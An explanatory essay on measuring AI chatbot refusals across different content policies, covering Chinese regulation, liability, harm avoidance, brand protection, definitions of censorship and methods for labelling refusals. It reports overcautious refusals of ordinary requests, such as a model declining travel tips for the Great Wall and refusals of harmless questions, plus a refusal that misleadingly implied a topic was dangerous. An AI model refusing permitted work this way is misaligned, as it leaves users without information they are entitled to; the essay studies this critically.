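# Can AI refusals be measured on a common scale when the content policies behind them differ?

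## What refusals are and where the restrictions come from

AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, refuse to answer some questions. A Chinese model may say it cannot discuss June 1989, when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Another company's model may give much the same reply to someone who asks how much of a drug to take. The first refusal restricts discussion of a political event and the second is meant to prevent injury, but a researcher counting refusals records each as one refusal.

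An explicit refusal is a response that openly declines the request, including an error message or a preset message from a filter. Models also dodge questions or leave things out without saying so, but detecting those behaviors takes other methods. Refusals come from a content policy, the set of restrictions on what a model will produce. Some developers publish their policies. When they don't, outsiders have to infer the restrictions from what the model does.

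The usual measure is the refusal rate. A tester sends a model N questions, each of them k times, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Let r(i, j) be 1 if the response to question i on run j is a refusal, and 0 if it is not. Then:

refusal rate = (sum of all r(i, j)) / (N × k)

A refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of responses. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations each, which makes 14,500 responses per model. BaiChuan, a Chinese model from 2023, refused 60.23% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. DeepSeek's 2025 model refused about 36% of the time, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, and ChatGLM, also Chinese, 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

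Every refusal adds the same amount to the score, whatever the question was about. On a test with fifty political questions and fifty medical ones, a model that refuses all the political questions and a model that refuses all the medical ones both score 50%. The score is valid as a count of refusals but can be misleading as a measure of censorship.

### Where a restriction can sit

A restriction can act at several points between building a model and showing its response to a user. The earliest is the training data, the text from which the model learns. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left little about protests in the Chinese-language text available to developers, so a model may not know much about them. Regulators can also act on the data directly. After a 2025 enforcement campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reported that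 BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources". A gap in knowledge can be counted as a refusal, because the stock phrases Pan and Xu searched for in short responses included "I do not know".

Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. Models typically learn to decline at this stage. What they learn is stored in the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, cites the R1dacted study, in which researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 from downloaded weights instead of through DeepSeek's website and still found the censorship.

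Restrictions can also come from the system prompt, a set of instructions that whoever runs the service places before the user's words. Two companies can therefore run identical weights and get different refusals. This affected CEIAS's experiment on four Chinese models, which it accessed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies. Some of those companies may add system prompts or run modified versions of the models, so the results describe what an OpenRouter user might see, and the underlying models could behave differently.

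The last source of restrictions is the external filter, a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. When Pan and Xu tried the chatbots by hand, certain prompts made Ernie Bot suggest a change of topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history. Their refusal rates don't include this behavior because they collected their data through the API, the interface that other software uses to access a model.

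A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and how it is accessed. Downloaded weights have only the restrictions learned in training, while a consumer app may add a system prompt and a filter. A request can be always refused through one means of access and never through another, as happened in 2024 with a handful of people's names that ChatGPT would not print.

### Four sources of restriction

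Besides the layer where it acts, a restriction has a source, which is the reason it exists. The main sources are state mandates, legal liability, harm avoidance and brand protection.

The clearest state mandate is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15 of that year. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and other uses that do not reach the public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment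 and register their algorithms.

The Interim Measures do not list questions that a model must refuse. Companies have to work out for themselves what harms the nation's image, and the regulator then checks their work. Technical standards have since set numerical thresholds for this check. CEIAS describes the current rules, whose latest standard took effect in November 2025. A provider submits 2,000 test questions, and the model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved bounds. The model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

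The Chinese state already grades models on their refusals, and a refusal that counts against a model in a foreign censorship ranking can help it pass China's own test. The 5% ceiling on refusals of harmless questions may not restrain models much. CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write those questions themselves. If so, a model can pass and still refuse harmless questions that touch on a sensitive subject.

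Other governments also try to influence what models produce, by different means. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would apply the existing ban on deceiving consumers to companies that market AI systems. The FTC (2026) explained in its announcement that a company could be breaking that ban if it distorts its model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends. The agency also said Colorado appeared to be using its AI law to coerce companies into altering their models' outputs. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

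The FTC proposal is very different from the Chinese rules. It interprets a consumer law, its comment period closed on July 31, and its Federal Register entry gives no effective date. Governments can also push for fewer refusals, and this proposal might do that. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, a critical piece in Tech Policy Press, quotes a line from the draft against using AI to "silence or censor lawful expression of dissent".

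Legal liability as a source of restrictions is unusually well documented for song lyrics. Music publishers, including Universal and Concord, sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in October 2023. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails against reproducing copyrighted text and apply similar ones to future models. It may change them as long as they do not become materially less effective. If lyrics get through, the publishers can complain in writing, and Anthropic must investigate and reply. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. The wider case is still open. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that a hearing on October 21, 2026 ended without a ruling. OpenAI, the maker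 of ChatGPT, has lost a case over nine song lyrics in a Munich court, though the European Audiovisual Observatory noted that the judgment was not yet final.

The most familiar source of restrictions is harm avoidance. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help building a weapon, for a method of suicide, or for a drug dose. The law can also require harm avoidance. Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which also contains the clause on subversion, forbids endangering the "physical and psychological well-being" of others. A Chinese model may therefore refuse a question about self-harm because of both its developer's judgment and a state rule.

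Brand protection is the hardest source to document, since companies seldom announce that a topic would embarrass them. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) describes ChatGPT's filters as there partly to spare OpenAI embarrassment, but that is the journalist's interpretation. Google's Gemini chatbot refused questions about elections in 2024. A false statement about a candidate would have embarrassed Google, but it could also have misled voters, so the refusals don't show which concern motivated the restriction.

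### When one refusal has several sources

The names blocked in ChatGPT show how hard it can be to separate the sources of a restriction. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By late 2024 users had found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to print his name or one of several others. Ars Technica traced this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the consumer apps, so the same test would have recorded a refusal every time through the app and never through the API.

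Liability looks like the source of the block on Hood's name, but it fits the other names less well. Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal, told reporters that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. He wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) that the block on his name lasted more than a year. Mark Walters did sue OpenAI for defamation, yet ChatGPT printed his name without trouble. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggested that another blocked name, David Mayer, might be that of a theater historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with somebody else. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted the block. If OpenAI's explanation is right, some refusals are accidents with no source in the sense used here, but they still count in the refusal rate.

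In the lyrics case, Anthropic built its guardrails before any court told it to, presumably with lawsuits in mind. Since January 2025, a federal court has had the power to enforce them, so what began as company policy is now also a legal obligation. The refusal looks the same to the user as it did before.

The causes of refusal are harder to separate on political questions, and Pan and Xu tested state mandate against other explanations. If Chinese-language training data explained the refusals, Chinese models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was far smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If Chinese companies simply built weaker or more cautious models, those models should refuse harmless questions too, but the gap between the two groups narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions. The tested version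 of ChatGLM, which predates the Interim Measures, refused least among the Chinese models, although its academic origins might explain that.

This makes regulation a likely cause of much of the gap. Pan and Xu's study is observational, so it does not prove this, and they do not claim that it does. The other explanations may each contribute something. The evidence also does little to explain any single refusal. For example, DeepSeek refused to give them tips on visiting Mutianyu, a stretch of the Great Wall popular with tourists. Their best guess is that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal, but no rule or company document confirms or refutes this.

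The cause of refusals is also unclear for models from companies under no Chinese mandate. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten commercial models in March 2026 by requesting protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, reports that the models refused on average 14% of requests about countries that permit criticism of their rulers, 34% about countries that restrict it, and 45% about China. All the requests came from Australia, where such material is legal. The Board could not determine the cause, but it mentions several possible causes, which could all contribute to a single refusal: biases that models absorb from training data, the effects of later training, and companies' own choices about risk and liability under direct or indirect government influence.

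### What two scores would need in common

People compare models' refusals for different purposes. Pan and Xu study whether state regulation affects AI output, and they offer their questions to other researchers as a benchmark. Chinese regulators use test results to decide which services may launch. The Oversight Board uses its figures to argue that companies should disclose how they respond to government requests. CEIAS reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service warned in 2026 that DeepSeek conceals key information about the country's security. According to CyberScoop, the America First Legal Foundation, a conservative campaign group, urged the FTC to adopt its proposal in full and claimed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models present progressive values as neutral truth.

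The figures lose detail when others cite them. CEIAS summarizes Pan and Xu's result as refusal rates of 30 to 60% for Chinese models, which omits ChatGLM's 10% rate.

Ranking models by refusal rate assumes that a higher rate means a more restrictive model. Suppose a content policy restricts a model by some amount C, and let R be the model's refusal rate. Two models are on a common scale only if R = f(C), where f is the same increasing function for both. Equal refusal rates then mean equal restriction, even if the policies differ.

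The function will differ between the models if the test recognizes one model's refusals more reliably than the other's. It will also differ if one model answered through an app and the other through an API, or if the questions mostly cover topics that one policy restricts much more than the other. Better testing could in principle fix these problems. C itself poses a harder one, because adding up different restrictions, such as those on discussing Tiananmen and drug doses, requires someone to decide how much weight each gets.

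## Whether the reason for a restriction should count

Comparing restrictions first requires deciding which ones to include. Most of what ChatGPT or Claude declines to do would be excluded if a refusal counted as censorship only when a government was behind it, but if every refusal counted, refusing to explain how to make nerve gas would be censorship in the same sense as refusing to discuss Tiananmen. Researchers disagree about this, but they mostly use the word "censorship" for whatever they measure.

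### Rival definitions of censorship

Pan and Xu have the narrowest definition. They define censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and that companies carry out because regulation compels them to. Companies can be censors under this definition because authoritarian governments often leave enforcement to them, but a refusal that only protects a brand doesn't count.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a refusal comes from the government or the company. A Chinese company that has to guess what the Interim Measures forbid may refuse things that no official would have minded. DeepSeek's refusal to give travel tips for the Great Wall may be an example. *Tools for Thinking About Censorship*, an essay by a scholar of the history of censorship, notes that when a publisher or film studio suppresses a work, people first ask whether the government did it or the company did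 it because of pressure. Both can be responsible when a government leaves enforcement to companies.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) defines censorship without requiring a government to be involved. It first describes censorship as the deliberate restriction, modification or suppression of a model's outputs. A footnote then drops the requirement that it be deliberate, because outsiders often can't tell whether anyone intended a particular gap in a model's answers. The researchers asked 14 models about political figures. They call a refusal "hard censorship" and the omission of something that most other models mention "soft censorship".

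Intention still affects what Noels and colleagues count. They set aside answers that are simply false, because they think a company is unlikely to steer its model into making things up. Pan and Xu count false answers. In their study, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat this as a sign of censorship, while Noels and colleagues would discard it as unreliable.

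A third approach compares a model with its peers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) uses "global censorship" for topics that DeepSeek-R1 and a set of reference models all refuse, such as instructions for making explosives, and "local censorship" for topics that R1 refuses but the reference models answer. Anyone can check which term applies by running the models. But the paper also says that local censorship reflects the policies or intentions of the model's owner, and running the models can't show that.

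Their two categories also don't cover cases where some reference models refuse and others answer. When building their set of test questions, Naseh and colleagues dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful. This choice of models matters a lot, because a refusal to discuss Tiananmen is local next to three American models but would look much more global next to three Chinese ones. American models also disagree among themselves. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that in the Oversight Board's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. Whether another model's refusal to write that flyer counts as local therefore depends on which of these two is the reference.

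The definitions give different results for the same cases:

| Case | Government mandate | Any refusal or omission | Comparison with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model refuses to discuss June 1989 | Censorship, if the rules caused the refusal | Censorship | Local next to American models |
| All major models refuse to explain how to build a bomb | Censorship only where a law requires the refusal | Censorship | Global |
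| ChatGPT stops with an error at a person's name | Probably not, although defamation law may have played a part | Censorship | Local, if other models print the name |
| An American model omits a protest that its training data barely mentions | Not censorship | Censorship, if most other models mention the protest | Unclear, because no company policy is involved |

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thinks the word "censorship" doesn't pick out a distinct kind of act. His essay "The Ontology of Censorship" appeared in Getty's *Censorship and Silencing*, a 1998 collection whose introduction summarizes the argument. All speech depends on processes that make some things sayable and others not, such as schools choosing what to teach and libraries choosing what to buy. If "censorship" describes every such process, the word no longer distinguishes anything. Yet people still use it as an accusation.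 Schauer concludes that they apply it after deciding that the wrong party controlled the content.

In *Silencing oneself, silencing others*, Candea recounts Schauer's example that many Americans have no objection to librarians choosing which books to stock, but would object if the government told librarians which ones to remove. The same book could be missing from the shelf either way. Schauer thinks censorship is inevitable and even desirable, and that people are really arguing about which group should do it.

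On this view, a Chinese regulator and an American company do the same kind of thing when they restrict an AI model. Anyone who calls only one of them a censor is taking a position on who should decide what models produce. A ranking of models by "censorship" would then partly reflect the ranker's opinion of governments and companies.

Schauer's argument doesn't make that opinion arbitrary, because people can give reasons for trusting one group over another. Candea suggests that people accept silencing more readily from experts who also submit to strict limits, such as long training and professional standards. This is only a hypothesis, but it gives anyone judging a company's content policy a reason to ask what rules bind the people who write it. The introduction to the Getty volume also warns against treating every kind of silencing as equivalent, because that hides the difference between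 a state that suppresses speech by law and a market that merely fails to supply it. The broad definition that Noels and colleagues use makes measurement possible but has this problem, because the resulting number can't show whether a state was involved.

### The argument for ignoring motive

Suppose two models both decline to say what happened in Beijing in June 1989. One company is following a state rule, and the other wants to avoid offending its customers. A student who asks either model learns nothing about the killings. This makes it tempting to leave motive out of the measurement altogether:

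1. A scale of restriction should give equal numbers to equal losses for the user.
2. When two models withhold identical content, the user's loss is equal.
3. Therefore, the motive for withholding it should not affect the number.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only when the missing content is identical. It doesn't help us compare a missing account of a protest with a missing drug dose.

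Ignoring the reason for a refusal also has practical advantages. Outsiders can observe what a model withholds much more easily than why it does so. A scale that penalized refusals less when they were made for safety reasons would give companies an incentive to describe political or commercial restrictions as safety measures.

Premise 1 is reasonable for measuring what users can't get. It is weaker for measuring censorship, because an accusation of censorship usually means that someone has done wrong, and users can lose access to something without that being true. For example, a public court order requires Anthropic to stop Claude from reproducing some song lyrics. The order protects the publishers' claims and binds both sides to a procedure for complaints. If an official privately told a company to stop its model from reciting a poem that is out of copyright, the user would also lose one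 text, so under premise 1 both cases would get the same score. Most people would say that only the official had censored anything. They would be judging legitimacy, that is, whether the party imposing the restriction had the right to impose it and used a proper procedure.

The premise also leaves out everyone except the user. When ChatGPT stopped at Jonathan Turley's name, users lost some information about a law professor, but Turley also had a complaint, whether or not he used ChatGPT. Whittington (2024), in *Should We Trust the Censor?*, lists three common liberal defenses of free speech: it helps to identify the truth, it lets democracy function by tolerating dissent, and it respects human dignity and autonomy. A count of missing content fits the first defense best. Bishop (2024), in *Adding Insult to Injury*, asks whether censorship is insulting. If it is, the insult might well depend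 on the censor's reasons, which a count of missing content would not measure.

The second premise is harder to defend. The same missing content can harm some users much more than others, depending on whether they agreed to the restriction, whether they know about it and whether they can find the content elsewhere.

A refusal should not count as a loss when the user chose the restriction behind it. Someone who is trying to stop gambling might set up an assistant so that it never discusses betting odds. When the assistant refuses, it does what its user wanted. Another user may get the same refusal because a company imposed the restriction without asking, and it would be odd to record the same loss for both. In practice, this won't excuse many restrictions, since few users choose a content policy in any meaningful way, and accepting long terms of service is weak evidence of agreement.

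Disclosure affects more cases. After an explicit refusal, a user knows that something is missing and can look for it elsewhere, but a silent omission gives no warning. Pan and Xu point out that this matters most for people who know little about a subject. Someone who asks about Tiananmen to test a model already knows what it should say, whereas someone who wants to learn about Chinese history may not notice a gap. A refusal can also mislead. In an example from Naseh and colleagues, R1 declined a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square and described itself as an assistant for "helpful and harmless" responses, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the subject was dangerous.

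The availability of alternatives may matter even more. If one American company avoids a topic to protect its brand, a user can switch to a competitor's app. A state mandate can also remove the alternatives. China blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia in 2015 and began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Someone in Shanghai who gets a refusal from DeepSeek therefore has fewer alternatives than someone in Chicago who gets the same refusal for the same reason.

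A scale based only on the user's loss would have to score global censorship as a severe restriction, because no model will answer the question. Local censorship attracts the complaints, but the user loses less because, by definition, other models will answer. Many global refusals concern weapons or child abuse material and may prevent serious harm to others, so the user's greater loss doesn't make them worse overall.

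Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands, because it ignores consent, disclosure and alternatives. These often go along with particular motives, but a tester can record all three without knowing why a company restricted its model. The premise becomes plausible if it says that identical missing content is an equal loss when these three conditions are also equal. With that change, the argument works for a scale of user loss. It doesn't work for a scale of censorship as Pan and Xu define it, because their definition includes the source of the restriction.

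Knowing the source of a restriction is useful even to someone who only cares about what users lose, because it indicates who could lift the restriction. OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer's name on its own. Anthropic can't simply drop its guardrails on lyrics, and a Chinese company that started answering questions about June 1989 would have to deal with the regulator. So there is a good case for reporting the source next to the score where it is known.

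### Inferring the reason from the refusals

The source of a restriction is often unknown, and Pan and Xu tried to infer it from how models behave. They drew their 145 questions from events that earlier research had found censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually. The questions therefore focus on subjects the Chinese state objects to, and they can't measure how much a model restricts other subjects.

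Pan and Xu put the questions to four Chinese models and five American ones: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. They used 2025 versions of DeepSeek and GPT-4o and 2023 versions of the rest. They ran 100 conversations per model, shuffling the questions each time, but could not get the full 100 from Ernie Bot at every setting. When questioned in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time and the American models at most 2.8%.

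Pan and Xu also examined the answers the models gave. BaiChuan's were the shortest, averaging 172 characters, and the Chinese models' answers were still shorter than the other models' after Pan and Xu removed refusals. They also counted "completely inaccurate" answers, which fail to convey the key parts of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, has to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at around 22%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had the lowest rate of the Chinese models, at 8.32%, and the GPT models ranged from 6% to 10%. Pan and Xu excluded Llama because some of its answers were in English.

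Some of the inaccurate answers look like censorship. A Chinese model asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, replied that no official information in China identified him as one. A Chinese model asked about internet censorship described the government's management of the internet as lawful and didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The Liu Xiaobo answer is harder to interpret because, as Pan and Xu acknowledge, a model with little training data on a subject can also make things up. The inaccuracy rate is therefore weaker evidence of a mandate than the refusal rate. The two rates also rank the models differently. BaiChuan refused the most but tied for the fewest inaccurate answers among the Chinese models.

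The difference in refusal rates is large, but by itself it doesn't show that regulation caused it, because a company's location affects more than the law it has to follow. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* studies how models from different regions assess political figures. It says that a model's region of origin influences its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation of its outputs, and that these are hard to separate from outside. Pan and Xu used three checks to try to separate them.

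The first check compared refusals in Chinese and English for every model except Ernie Bot, which was tested only in Chinese. The difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, which is decent evidence that training data isn't the whole explanation. But this assumes that what a model learns from Chinese text mainly affects its answers in Chinese. If it also affects answers in English, training data could explain more of the refusals than the check suggests.

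For the second check, Pan and Xu left out questions about dissidents and repressive events. The gap narrowed on the 30 less sensitive questions that remained, so general weakness or caution can't explain most of the gap.

The way Pan and Xu chose the 30 questions limits what this check can show. They picked the topics by judgment and then confirmed that information about them was available on Baidu, a Chinese search engine that censors its results. A model trained on Chinese text would therefore probably know something about these topics. If Chinese models refuse other questions because censorship has removed the relevant text from their training data, the difference should also shrink on these 30. A company that avoids controversy for commercial reasons might produce the same pattern. The check rules out general caution but can't distinguish a mandate from either of these explanations.

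The third check compared models from before and after the Interim Measures. The later Chinese models refused much more than ChatGLM, while American models changed little over the same period. This is consistent with the Measures increasing refusals, but ChatGLM was the only earlier Chinese model in the comparison, and its academic origins also set it apart. China also censored online platforms long before 2023, so even models from before the Measures faced some state pressure.

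The three checks together don't amount to proof, because each tests a single rival explanation. An explanation that combines censored training data, commercial caution and technical differences could pass all three. The study also compares different models rather than one model under two sets of rules. A stronger test would follow one company's model before and after a new rule, or compare the company's service for the mainland public, which the Interim Measures cover, with its service for users abroad, which they don't.

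Pan and Xu define censorship by its source, but a refusal rate doesn't record the source. By their definition, BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate is a censorship rate only if the government's rules caused all of those refusals.

Documents can be better evidence of motive than refusals are. In its report on the 2025 enforcement campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China named two companies, 360 and DeepInsight Technology, that had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". This ties the companies' changes directly to the regulator, but it doesn't show why a filter blocked any particular request. Asking the model doesn't show this either, because models' stated reasons for refusing are unreliable.

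### Restrictions that nobody chose

The company that built a model may have had no motive for some of the gaps in its answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how government control of the media affects models through their training data. They first examined CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this material by excluding those sites.

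OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models indirectly. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and checked whether the models finished them. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included such phrases.

To test how such text affects a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese, on three separate sets of documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and general Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had smaller effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the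 model denied that China was an autocracy, though the original model had said it was.

This experiment establishes a cause because the researchers changed the training data themselves. It can't show how much the same process affected commercial models, whose developers train them differently. For those, Waight and colleagues compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which, and they picked the one from the Chinese question as more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time. When a language model was the judge, it picked the answer from the Chinese question as more favorable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political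 speech* gives an example from this research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that "it depends" on the definition.

The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that each have at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favorably in that language than in English. This part of the study is correlational, so other differences between the countries could contribute to the result.

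The extra training on Chinese news had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese, but it also affected other languages, including English. A small difference between a model's Chinese and English refusals in Pan and Xu's language check is therefore compatible with some influence from training data. But the GPT models had apparently learned from Chinese state media too, and they almost never refused Pan and Xu's questions, even in Chinese. State media in the training data may make a model's answers more favorable without making it refuse. Waight and colleagues measured favorability, so their results don't show how much inherited material contributes to refusals.

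Research cited by Noels and colleagues is more closely related to refusals. It found that Western models avoid topics prohibited in China when users write in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, but not when they write in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. This fits an explanation based on training data, since mainland censorship would mostly affect text in the mainland's script. The finding is somewhat at odds with the Llama experiment, where the effect spread readily to Traditional Chinese, but that experiment concerned favorable answers rather than avoided topics.

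Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on commercial models has so far been indirect and unintentional. The Chinese state chose to control its own media, but there is no evidence that it ordered American companies to change their models or that those companies wanted to please it. Pan and Xu's definition therefore excludes these gaps in the models' answers. This is the strongest case for a scale that ignores motive, because someone who asks about Chinese politics can still get an incomplete answer, and a scale based on motive would record no restriction.

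A developer may also lack a motive only at first. If it didn't know that its training data included state media, it can't have chosen the result. But if it then reads the study and releases its next model without trying to correct the problem, it has made a decision of some kind, even if its only reason is that the correction would be expensive. The model's answers could be the same in both cases.

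## Recognising an explicit refusal

Before anyone can calculate a refusal rate, a person or a program has to label every response. Most are easy to label because the model either does what was asked or says it can't help. But some companies' models produce many more unclear responses than others do, so how a study labels these can change its ranking of the models.

### Grades of response

Suppose a tester asks for a limerick that mocks a president. Five grades cover almost everything that can come back:

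| Grade | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Delivers what the user asked for | A limerick that mocks the president |
| Partial answer | Delivers a recognizable part of it | Two mocking lines and no more |
| Deflection | Avoids the request without openly declining it | A limerick that praises the president |
| Explicit refusal | Openly declines | "I can't help with that." |
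| Error | Contains no answer at all | A notice that a safety filter blocked the request |

An error is a kind of explicit refusal if a content filter caused it, but not if the connection failed.

Few studies keep all five grades apart. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tests whether models will write contentious speech, sorts responses into "complete", "evasive" and "denial". The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the full report on its March 2026 tests, separates only refusals from fulfilled requests and counts evasive responses as refusals. The Board defined refusal separately for each of its seven prompts. A satirical poem with no criticism in it counted as a refusal, as did a response that weighed both sides of a question when the prompt had demanded a yes or no.

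The Board's refusal rate of 41% on questions of political opinion includes responses that discussed the politician but withheld a verdict. Counting these as refusals is a sensible way to find out whether a model did as it was told. Pan and Xu's refusal rates for Chinese models are in the same range but measure something quite different.

Partial answers cause similar problems. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on biological research questions. On the riskiest questions, nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help, which doesn't show up in a simple count of refusals. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese models' extra refusals of requests about China rise from 18.4 to 32.3 points when partial answers are counted as refusals.

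Researchers don't agree on what "partial" means. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, call an answer partial if it leaves some of the task undone. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, use "partial refusal" for a response that carries out the instruction but adds a disclaimer or ethical remarks. Their example is an essay arguing that Canadians shouldn't hold important jobs in technology, which opens with a disclaimer that it isn't meant to spread stereotypes. The user still gets the essay, so Li and colleagues would presumably call it full compliance.

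Leaving out errors caused by content filters makes a heavily filtered model look more open than its users would find it. The Oversight Board switched off the hosting companies' content filters and excluded 476 of 14,000 requests that had failed for what it judged to be technical reasons. Noels and colleagues instead counted filter errors as refusals. They report that Gemini refused more with its default safety filters on, although they list different versions of Gemini for the two runs.

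### Keyword lists

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for phrases like "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tests this method on 200 responses that two people had labeled, using a list of 31 phrases from an existing safety benchmark. Of the responses the list flagged, 93% were refusals. But it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the sample, mostly because the model had declined in indirect language. With both kinds of error included, the list would give a count of 57 refusals instead of 94.

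Keyword lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, and that this had fallen to between 0 and 4% by early 2026. A list that depended on "I'm sorry" would show a steep drop in refusals over those two years even if the models had refused just as often. The wording also varies within a model family. Of two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, the smaller apologized in 14% of its refusals and the larger in 61%.

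A tester can reduce the problem by building a separate list for each model. Khorramrouz and Levy collected the replies that each model repeated most often, confirmed by hand that these were refusals, and then searched for them. This classified about 72% of all responses, and a language model sorted the rest. Noels and colleagues found preset messages similarly, by looking for identical text in replies to different questions. GigaChat and YandexGPT, both Russian, produced such messages, and Baidu's chatbot did so occasionally.

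The advantage of fixed rules is that anyone can rerun them years later and get the same labels. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* dataset still scores responses by refusal phrases, but keeps the original text so that others can regrade it with a language model.

### Human coders and judge models

Researchers test automatic methods against human coders, who agree well when they have precise rules. After three rounds of practice and revision, two of the researchers in Li and colleagues' study gave the same grade to all 100 responses they both read. The Oversight Board's reviewers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.964, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But coders can apply a rule consistently even if the rule is wrong to count a poem without criticism as a refusal.

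People can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so most large studies now use a judge model, a language model that classifies other models' responses. The Oversight Board built seven classifiers from a language model, one per prompt, and they agreed with human labels on 97% of 390 responses. The classifiers missed five refusals and wrongly flagged five answers, so their total of 206 refusals matched the human count, which is reassuring about the overall rate. The Board found no pattern in the errors, but ten errors spread over ten models are too few to show whether the classifiers judged one company's models more harshly than another's.

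Errors in labelling refusals don't always cancel out. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the joint verdict of two judge models with one human's labels, on a sample weighted toward difficult responses. The verdict matched the human's label on 81 of 89 responses. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judge models labelled a response as a refusal or a partial answer when the human had labelled it as compliance, which would inflate the refusal rate.

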